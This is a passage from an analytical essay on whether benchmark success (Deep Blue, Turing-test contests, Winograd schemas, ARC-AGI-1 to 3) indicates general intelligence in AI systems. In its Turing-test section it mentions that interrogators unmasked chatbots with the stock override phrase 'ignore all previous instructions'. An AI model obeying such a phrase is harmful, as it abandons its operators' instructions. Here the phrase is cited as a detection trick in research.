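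In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. It chose its moves by search. A search program generates its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its replies to those, and so on. It scores the position at the end of each line with a formula, then picks the move that leads to the best score if both sides play well. It can't search to the end of the game, because with about 38 legal moves per turn, a game of 42 moves a side could go in roughly 10¹³³ ways. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe building the machine around 480 special-purpose chips. In longer searches it examined 126 million positions per second on average. In three minutes it could check every line about six moves deep for each player, and it followed the more forcing lines further.

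Deep Blue relied on a good deal of chess knowledge as well as speed. After an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996, Campbell and colleagues decided that the search was good enough and spent most of their time on the scoring formula. It grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000, covering things like king safety and trapped pieces. People had supplied this knowledge, and it was useless for anything except scoring chess positions.

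After the 1996 match, Davis wrote that Deep Blue couldn't discuss poetry or answer elementary questions about chess, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. The 1997 machine had the same basic design, so Hofstadter's prediction was wrong. Deep Blue calculated good replies to positions that nobody had foreseen, but its method worked only for chess. It therefore had neither Descartes' universal reason nor a separate device for every situation.

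McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, uses a hypothetical game to illustrate how narrow chess programs were: chess on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, because they divide a position into parts and think about each one separately. A program that examined every move would have too many moves to consider to look far ahead. Deep Blue couldn't have played at all without new hardware, because its chips generated moves with a fixed 8-by-8 grid of circuits.

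McCarthy had hoped that researchers would learn general lessons from chess, as geneticists had from the fruit fly. He liked the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod's remark that chess was the *Drosophila* of AI. Researchers could have learned those lessons even if no machine ever became champion. But they wanted to win tournaments, so they relied on computing power and dropped methods that harder problems would need, such as picking out a few promising moves to think about. McCarthy compared them to geneticists who had spent their careers breeding fruit flies to race, and who would have learned some science but mainly produced very fast flies.

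### Conversation contests

The first public contest based on the Turing test took place in Boston in November 1991. Hugh Loebner had established a prize for the most humanlike program, and Dennett chaired the committee that ran it. The committee knew that no program could pass an unrestricted test, so it limited each conversation to one topic and told the judges not to use "trickery or guile." Dennett had warned about weakened conditions of this sort. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the result from a referee's point of view.

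Six programs and two people took part. The ten judges had answered a newspaper advertisement and had no special knowledge of computers. Five of them classified the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, as human. It mostly repeated the judges' words with the pronouns changed and added stock remarks triggered by keywords. When a judge mentioned the weather and being ready for some fun, the program replied that everybody talks about the weather, then asked why the judge needed to say "now you think you're ready for some fun."

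Weintraub cleverly chose "whimsical conversation" as his topic, so if the program ignored a question or produced nonsense, that counted as whimsy. Shieber later asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked the program, and both of his answers would have broken the rules. Three judges classed Cynthia Clay, a woman who talked about Shakespeare, as a computer. One of them thought no human would know so much about the subject.

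Hutchens (1997) reports in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* that programs did considerably worse in the 1995 contest, which allowed any topic and any kind of question. The judges that year also worked in the computer industry, most of them as journalists, so the broader questions may not explain all of the difference. Hutchens entered two programs in the 1996 contest and calls them "glorious hacks." He also describes a rival program by Thomas Whalen, which played a barely literate cleaner who worked nights and so never read newspapers or watched evening television. This gave the program an excuse for not knowing about anything except trouble at work, a story Whalen had prepared and tried to get the judges to ask about.

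Eugene Goostman, a program, also had a persona that could excuse poor answers, that of a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine. In June 2014 the organisers of a Turing test event announced that it was the first program to pass the test (University of Reading, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history*, 2014). It had convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute chats, and the organisers treated the 30% in Turing's forecast as a pass mark. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman”*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that the program said it couldn't choose right now when he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, and that it gave the number of legs on a camel as "something between 2 and 4".

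Ten out of thirty is also a weak result statistically. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a public online test that included ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions. Judges took ELIZA for human in 22% of its games. A program with a 22% chance of fooling each judge would fool at least 10 out of 30 about one time in ten. The judges and conditions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Goostman may not have been much more convincing than a program nearly fifty years older.

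### A controlled test

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a much better experiment using Turing's original arrangement, with a person and a machine in every game. Their 284 participants were undergraduates in San Diego and workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each game lasted up to five minutes, with the two conversations side by side on a split screen. After exclusions, there were 1,023 games. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the study on the Prolific workers to see whether the results would repeat.

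They tested three language models, systems that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama 3.1. All three received a basic prompt telling them to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama also had instructions to play a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture, usually wrote fewer than five words and never ended a sentence with a full stop. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human. Guessing would give 50%.

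| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with the character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA was included to check whether interrogators were just guessing. If they had been, every machine would have won about half its games and appeared to pass. They picked the person over ELIZA 77% of the time, so they could tell some machines from people. With the character, GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than the people it competed against, in both groups. Even with the basic prompt, it met the standard in Turing's forecast, since interrogators identified the person in only 64% of games, below his maximum of 70%.

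These scores are hard to interpret as measurements of intelligence. GPT-4o and ELIZA did about equally well, though GPT-4o could write computer programs and translate between dozens of languages and ELIZA could do neither. GPT-4.5 doubled its score when it was instructed to write like a teenager and not to show wide knowledge, though its abilities were the same in both conditions. Showing wide knowledge may have hurt Cynthia Clay, a human participant whom some judges mistook for a computer in 1991.

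The interrogators' questions help explain this. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried a standard trick for disrupting chatbots, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few did. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was too rude or sarcastic to fit their idea of an AI. The interrogators weren't the expert, suspicious judges Dennett had in mind, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-4.5 would have done against such judges.

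Jones and Bergen don't think that simple tricks can explain the whole result. A machine in this test has to seem more human than a real person who is trying to win, and dropping full stops isn't enough to do that. They also argue that language models are so flexible partly because it is easy to give them a new character. This seems right, because Whalen had to write his cleaner's answers himself, while GPT-4.5 could improvise as a 19-year-old from a page of instructions.

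GPT-4.5 could also do much besides chat, including writing programs, summarising documents and answering questions in most academic subjects, which made it very different from Deep Blue or Weintraub's program. But it lacked some abilities that a defender of the quick-probe assumption would expect. Even newer models a year later could hardly score on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games.

### Pronoun puzzles

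The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 to replace the Turing test with one that would be easier to score and harder to cheat on. In its best-known puzzle, the test-taker must say what "it" refers to in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. People see this at once, apparently because they know how objects fit into containers.

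The puzzles come in pairs like this to block shortcuts. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the noun nearest the pronoun" will be right only half the time. Levesque also ruled out puzzles that word associations could solve. For example, he excluded one about a racecar passing a school bus "because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. People get about 95% of the puzzles right.

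*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best of six systems in a 2016 contest scored 58% on pronoun problems similar to Winograd schemas. In May 2019 a system reached 72.5% on the standard set of schemas, and by November another had reached 90.1%. The makers of both systems took language models already trained on a large amount of text and trained them further on puzzles of the same kind.

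Davis, who reviewed Hofstadter's book, had written most of the original puzzles, so this account of why the test failed comes partly from its makers. They had expected that a system that solved the puzzles would have common sense, and that it could then act intelligently in general. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that both expectations were false. They think the mistake was to assume that because people use common sense to solve the puzzles, a machine would have to as well.

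Another group found that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273 puzzles in the standard set. For example, people talk about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees. When researchers tightened the scoring and corrected for such flaws, the models' performance fell considerably. The larger problem was that the designers had guarded only against the shortcuts they could imagine, such as counting search results for a phrase. They had not imagined a model that could pick up far subtler patterns from billions of words, so the test was much less demanding for the programs of 2019 than for those of 2011.

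A person who knows that large things don't fit into small containers can use that knowledge to read a sentence, pack a van or program a robot. Kocijan and colleagues point out that a model trained on pronoun puzzles might be able to apply it only to pronouns. The models behind the 2019 results were less narrow than Deep Blue, since researchers could also adapt them to other language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. But they often couldn't pick the correct explanation for an answer they had got right, so their correct answers were poor evidence of common sense.

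This applies less clearly to later models that solve such puzzles without special training. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments with corrected puzzles didn't cover these models. A score of 90% is stronger evidence of other abilities if the model had no practice on pronouns than if it trained on thousands of similar examples.

### Moving the goalposts

People who build AI systems often complain that critics say a task requires intelligence, then change their minds when a machine does it. Claude Shannon anticipated this in 1950, when he wrote that a good chess program would force us either to admit that machines can think or "to further restrict our concept of" thinking. Hofstadter restricted the concept in 1996, after Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov. He said that he used to think chess required thought but now realised that it didn't, just as one can fly without flapping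 one's wings.

Davies (2006), in *Happy Deep Blue Day*, uses the same comparison to argue the opposite. We say that planes fly even though they don't flap their wings, so Davies argues that playing chess differently from Kasparov shouldn't count against Deep Blue.

Whether a machine's method matters depends on what one wants to infer from its performance. A passenger crossing the Atlantic needn't care whether a plane flaps its wings, but the difference matters to someone who has only seen birds fly and concludes that a plane can land on a branch. Similarly, Deep Blue's method doesn't make its chess moves any worse, but it gives us reason not to expect the machine to discuss poetry.

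Critics can therefore have a good reason to stop treating a test as a sign of general ability. Hofstadter's prediction implied that a champion program could do other things, and Deep Blue couldn't do them, so giving up the prediction was a response to evidence. A critic who dismissed a machine only because it had passed, without naming anything it still couldn't do, would have no such reason.

Some critics also objected before the machines succeeded. In February 2011 Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the pronoun challenge would produce clever techniques for "this very narrow type of linguistic disambiguation problem" but no understanding, a lesson he had apparently taken from chess. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that reached 72.5%. Craig Boutilier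 asked the designers whether solving the puzzles would convince them that a system was intelligent if they knew nothing else about it.

Supporters of AI have also made tests easier to pass. The Loebner committee restricted the topics because the programs would otherwise have had no chance, and Goostman's promoters treated Turing's forecast as a pass mark.

### How much three cases can show

Deep Blue became chess champion without general intelligence, which disproves the claim that only a generally intelligent machine could do so. GPT-4o's poor score on a Turing test shows that a capable system can fail one about as badly as ELIZA.

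We can't tell from three cases how often a hard test is a good guide to other abilities. Even if a third of such tests were good guides, three chosen at random would all fail with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. These three were also not chosen at random. They are famous partly because the results disappointed people, and a test that worked as expected would have caused less argument. Nor are they independent, since language models passed both of the later tests.

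The greater demands of language probably do not fully explain why machines that pass language tests are broader than machines that win at chess. Weintraub's program and GPT-4.5 both convinced many ordinary judges in short conversations, but only GPT-4.5 could do much else. Weintraub wrote his program for conversation, while OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 for many uses and Jones and Bergen added a page of instructions. How people built each system seems to have mattered more for its other abilities than the fact that it passed.

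Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any large set of short, similar questions can test common sense, because engineers can always train a system on more questions like them. They suggest giving machines larger, less predictable tasks, such as carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Engineers would find it harder to prepare a system for such a test, though it would also be harder to score.

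## The ARC-AGI tests of learning

The preparation that helped Deep Blue and the pronoun-puzzle models pass their tests also made their success a poor guide to their other abilities. One response is to judge a result partly by how much the system knew beforehand and how much practice it needed. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed this in 2019 and published a set of puzzles alongside it. ARC-AGI-3, the collection of games that leading models could barely play in early 2026, is the third version of that test.

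### Buying skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can get a program to almost any level of skill at a task by writing their own knowledge of the task into it, as IBM did, or by training it on an enormous amount of data. His extreme example is a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and looks up the nearest match to whatever is on the screen. It could play very well and still be useless for anything else. The program resembles Block's lookup machine, but it is practical because a game can generate as much data as the developer wants.

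OpenAI Five, a real system, came fairly close to this. It practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chollet thinks people overrate such feats because of how humans acquire skills. A person who plays chess well had to learn it, and could probably have learned other difficult things instead. We trust a driving test for much the same reason. A machine may have acquired its skill in some other way, so Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks.

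Learning ability is an attractive target for a proxy test because a machine that learns quickly could pick up many of the untested skills when needed. But people want more from a machine than fast learning, just as most patients would choose a surgeon with thirty years' experience over a student who learns faster. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that intelligence comes down to efficient learning but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence.

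### An average over all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already tried to define general intelligence mathematically. Their informal definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^{−K(μ)} V_μ^π

Here π is the agent, meaning anything that chooses actions, and μ is an environment, such as a game of chess, that sends the agent observations and rewards. V_μ^π is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could calculate, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.

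The formula adds up the agent's rewards in every environment and gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth. Dhar and colleagues' definition of generality has the same form but leaves the weights open, and this formula is one way to set them. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is a single, fairly complicated environment and Deep Blue can't do anything in the others. Even a simple program that repeats actions that brought rewards in the past would score higher.

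We can only approximate Υ, because nobody can compute K in general. If we find a program that describes an environment, we still have to show that no shorter program does. We could run all the shorter ones, but some may run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which.

The weights also depend on which programming language we use to measure length. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but K is in an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that some languages let a single environment determine an agent's score almost completely. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet the few that take less account for nearly the whole score. The formula therefore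 still requires someone to choose which tasks matter, although the choice is less visible.

### Skill per unit of knowledge and experience

Chollet makes that choice openly. He thinks intelligence only makes sense relative to some range of tasks, and uses the range that people can handle. Within it, he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and what it experiences into new skills. Leaving out some notation, the definition is

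intelligence = average over tasks of (value × skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

The terms mean roughly the following:

- Value is how much we care about the task, and skill is the standard the system reaches on it.
- Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system already contained before it started.
- Experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. Repeating something it has already absorbed adds nothing.
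- Generalisation difficulty is how much the solution needed in the test differs from the simplest one that would have worked in practice, after allowing for what the system started with.

Suppose a game is equally unfamiliar to two systems, and both learn it to the same standard. If prior knowledge and experience add up to 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other, the first gets four times as much credit. A system like Deep Blue gets almost none for chess, because it contained the solution from the start, so it had nothing to generalise.

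Chollet also measures these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute his definition either. As a practical substitute, he suggests comparing systems that start with similar knowledge, giving them the same small amount of practice, and testing them on tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen.

### Puzzles with coloured grids

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples, 3.3 on average, of a grid of coloured cells and the grid it turns into. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has to draw the result. They have three attempts to get it exactly right, including the size of the grid.

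In a simplified version of one puzzle, the first example shows three blue squares, two red crosses and a green L, and turns into a small grid with just a blue square. The rule could be to pick the blue shape, the square or the most common shape. In the second example, four red crosses and two blue squares turn into a red cross, which leaves the most common shape as the likeliest rule. It could still be the largest shape, if the crosses are bigger than the squares. The third example has one big yellow ring and two small green Ls, and turns into a green L, which rules out the largest shape. The test grid has five purple dots and some larger shapes, so the answer is a purple dot.

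Most people solve this quickly without having seen the rule before, though they need to know that the cells form objects and that objects can be counted. Chollet limited the puzzles to this kind of "core knowledge", which psychologists think people have from birth or soon after: objects hold together and persist, some things pursue goals, small numbers can be compared, and shapes can be symmetrical or inside one another. The puzzles involve no words or facts about the world. Chollet published 800 puzzles and kept another 200 hidden for scoring, so that developers couldn't solve them first and write the answers into a program.

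Chollet also expected that if a machine could solve the puzzles as well as people do, users could teach it a wide range of ordinary tasks with a few examples. His evidence was that people who do well on similar intelligence tests tend to do well at other mental tasks. This argument is odd, because he had just explained why skill at chess indicates intelligence in people but not in machines. He seems to have been aware of the problem, because he called his claims "highly speculative" and compared them to the disappointed hopes for chess. He also wrote that an ideal test would come with statistics relating success on it to success at real tasks, but nobody could collect those for machines until a machine could solve the puzzles.

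The puzzles remained hard for AI systems for five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations, and the best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, did far better than earlier language models. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation that Chollet co-founded, presents this as evidence that the test has predictive power. Scores stayed low while language models improved on most other benchmarks, then rose with the first reasoning models, which soon became useful for programming. This supports the test, but it is one episode, and the foundation drew the connection afterwards.

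### A second version

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but the puzzles combine several rules or apply them in sequence. They take people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. More than 400 people without training tried the puzzles to make sure people could solve every one. In May 2025 o3 scored 3%, which the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* treated as strong evidence that AGI was not close. By June 2026 the best models scored near 90%.

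Chollet and his colleagues think this improvement came partly from developers training models specifically for this kind of puzzle. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. The hidden puzzles then closely resemble ones the model has practised on, even though the details are new. Chollet told Fast Company that this was "preemptive brute forcing", according to an extract in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. Researchers have even got respectable scores from tiny networks trained only on ARC puzzles.

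The foundation's direct evidence is weaker. Models receive the grids as digits, and only the version for people has colours. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Gemini 3 had evidently seen ARC material in training. But the foundation publishes puzzles for people to practise on, so we can't tell from this whether Google trained the model on millions of imitations or how much of the score came from that.

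### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 games, of which 110 are hidden. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy and shows how the game works.

In one public game, cd82, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another used the paint. It never combined the two actions and scored zero. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished it.

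The designers tried to block the shortcuts they thought had weakened the earlier versions. They made the hidden games different from the public ones, and rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 attempts. To check that two games were really different, they asked whether a program that solved both could be less than half as long as two separate programs.

A model's score on a level is the square of h/a, where a is the number of actions it took and h is the number taken by the median person who finished the level on a first attempt. A model that needs twice as many actions as that person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first makes up a fifteenth of the score and the last a third. A model that takes fewer actions than the median person can get slightly more than full marks on a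 level, and the extra can make up for a weaker level but not an unfinished one.

Counting actions is a simple way to measure how much experience a player needs within a game. Chollet's definition also counts what the player knew and practised beforehand, which the score leaves out. A laboratory would lose no points for training a model on a million similar games, although the hidden games make such training less useful.

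The human figures come from nearly 500 members of the public, whom the foundation paid to play in San Francisco. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In 15 of these games, fewer than half of the players finished. A model that scores 100% has therefore done much better than an ordinary person would. The results also weaken the argument that people can solve the games, so a machine that can't isn't AGI, since many people fail most of them too.

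At launch, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Finishing only the first level of a five-level game, as efficiently as the median person, would earn a model nearly 7% for that game, so the models mostly failed to do even that. ARC Prize analyzed GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which both scored below 0.5%, and found that they often misidentified a new game as an old one like Tetris or Breakout. They also sometimes won a level by luck. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level despite wrongly inferring that clicking teleported its character, then kept relying on that inference and got stuck on the second.

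### Memory between moves

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI found its result surprising because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the foundation's software for running the test, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest parts.

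OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average person in the foundation's study would have scored 48%.

The foundation had a good reason to keep its harness minimal. Before launch, it let researchers at Duke University build a harness around a few public games, then tried it on others. The harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had evidently built part of the solution to some games into the harness, and the foundation wanted to measure only the model's intelligence.

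OpenAI's settings are different because they contain nothing about the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said that general settings available to every customer were fair, but harnesses built for the benchmark were not. He acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were reported clearly.

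The foundation now reports two scores. One comes from its standard harness, which gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward any notes the model writes. The other comes from the provider's harness, which uses the company's own features for keeping and summarising reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the foundation's figures for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

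| Model | Games | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | hidden | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | hidden | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness can affect a model's score more than the reasoning setting does. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the provider's harness with reasoning turned off, well above its best score on the standard harness.

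The standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, but the provider's harness is closer to what customers get, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in its products. The provider's harness also seems to give a fairer comparison with people, who had no notepad during the study but could remember what they had just been thinking. Whichever score is used, forgetting explains part of the apparent inability to learn in July.

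Some of it may also have been difficulty seeing the games. People look at a coloured picture, while the models get thousands of digits. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that this difficulty, not planning, mainly determines scores. The foundation disagrees, and cites the 97.1% result as proof that models can read the grids well enough. But the Duke harness let the model write programs to extract information from what it had seen, which may have helped it read the grids.

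### From one version to the next

The three versions have the same designer and assume similar basic knowledge. If success at one reflects a general ability to learn, it should predict success at the next fairly well. ARC Prize's *Results* lets us check this for models released between June and November 2026. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The table shows all six models that scored between 80% and 93% on ARC-AGI-2 and have a score on ARC-AGI-3.

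| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |

Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 score almost the same on the first two versions of ARC-AGI but 70 points apart on the third. Weaker models, like Inkling, score far lower on ARC-AGI-3 than on ARC-AGI-2. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%, and Mercury 3 Preview scored 61.8% and 0.17%. Of the 19 models with both scores, ten scored above 50% on ARC-AGI-2 and about 10% or less on ARC-AGI-3.

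Some of this is due to how the foundation runs and scores the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that results may come from either harness, but its table doesn't separate them. The 7.78% for GPT-5.6 came from the standard harness, and would have been considerably higher with OpenAI's settings. Squaring also makes slow play look like failure, but it can't fully explain a score like Inkling's. Under the launch rules, a model has to stop after using five times as many actions as the median person, so one that finished every level would score at least 4%.

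The rankings agree much better than the scores. Across the 19 models, the rank correlation between the second and third versions is about 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. ARC-AGI-2 results could therefore have been used to predict quite well which of two models would do better on ARC-AGI-3. Much of that agreement comes from the gap between the newest large models, which do well on both, and the smaller or older ones. Among the six models in the table, the order on ARC-AGI-2 is a poor guide to the order on ARC-AGI-3.

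ARC-AGI-2 scores were a reasonable proxy for how models would rank on the games, but a very bad one for whether a model could play them at all. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the games came out, expected them to require exploration, memory and planning that the puzzles did not. This plausibly explains the gap, but it also means that solving the puzzles did not show a general ability to learn. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test like this may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle, and that seems true of ARC-AGI-2.

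### The "AGI era"

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that OpenAI declared the "AGI era" based on the 99.9% score. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares that score with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Constantin points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. The Hacker News user intenex quotes an estimate from the scorecard that Sol would score around 30% with OpenAI's settings. The improvement would still be very large for a period of under two months.

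If ARC-AGI-3 stood for general ability, we would expect a similar jump on other benchmarks. OpenAI's table shows one on some of them. Astra scored 41.4% to Sol's 18.1% on AutomationBench, and 57.9% to 37.3% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The two models were nearly level on others, with Astra scoring 74.1% to Sol's 72.7% on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, and 60.3% to 59.9% on LifeSciBench, which covers biology. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9. Claude Opus 5 scored 63.1 on that index, despite scoring only 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. Much of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 was therefore specific to tasks like its games.

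The foundation was impressed by Astra but declined to call it AGI. With the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games, and says it was wrong. It also found that Astra wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation and used them to plan, which looks more like learning than random search.

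But the foundation repeated that saturation, the point at which the best systems score too high for a test to tell them apart, would not be "proof of achieving AGI." It noted that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules that always work the same way, and goals with a definite end, and that most things people do have none of these features. Astra was efficient in the number of actions it took, but not in money. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the people in the study received about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

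Chollet's comments over the year are harder to reconcile. In a February 2026 post quoted in the same Hacker News discussion, he expected models to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year. But he warned that scores would rise quickly if the big laboratories targeted the test, as he said they had done with ARC-AGI-2. At the launch, he said that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. After Astra's result, he wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he expected and would surprise many people.

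Fast improvement can't be good evidence of progress towards AGI if targeting the test would produce it too. To tell progress from targeting, we would need to know what OpenAI trained Astra on. OpenAI says that its harness settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement doesn't cover the training. Astra's 96.7% with reasoning turned off could mean that the model learns new games very easily, or that it had already practised on many like them.

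### Whether the bar keeps moving

A common complaint about ARC-AGI is that its makers replace it whenever machines pass. In the forum thread that quotes Chollet, one reader predicted that models would score high on the third version, believers would announce AGI, Chollet would say that companies had gamed the test, and he would then release ARC-AGI-4. Models did score high, OpenAI spoke of an AGI era, and the foundation is working on new benchmarks. But Chollet responded to Astra by saying that progress had been faster than he expected.

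The complaint is strongest against the first version. In 2019 Chollet predicted that a machine with human-level scores would be able to do a wide range of things people do, though he said this forecast might be completely wrong. In January 2025, shortly after o3's success, he described ARC-AGI-1 as the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. A pass meant much less by then than it had in the 2019 forecast.

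The later versions are easier to defend. The foundation describes the gap between machines and people as "definitionally a moving target", and says it designs each test to find what remains of that gap. Each time, it also showed that people could solve the new tasks and that the models that had done well on the old ones scored 3% or less. In April 2026 the foundation also lowered the human standard for ARC-AGI-3, from the second-best player to the median one, because a single lucky run could set the old standard.

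ARC-AGI's designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models, so a low score at launch is nearly guaranteed. It shows that a gap exists, but not how wide it is or how many other gaps there are. How long each version stays difficult is somewhat more informative. The first stayed difficult for about five years. Scores on the second rose from o3's level to nearly 90% in at most 15 months, and scores on the third rose from below 1% to 99.9% in less than six months. Scores may be rising faster because models are getting better at learning new things or because companies are getting better at preparing for ARC.

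In April 2026, the foundation introduced its human data with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Since September, the best models have matched or beaten the human results in that dataset when they can keep their reasoning between moves. The foundation may well be right that these models still can't handle open-ended problems as people do, but it doesn't yet have a new test on which people succeed and the models fail.

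## Whether benchmark scores rise together

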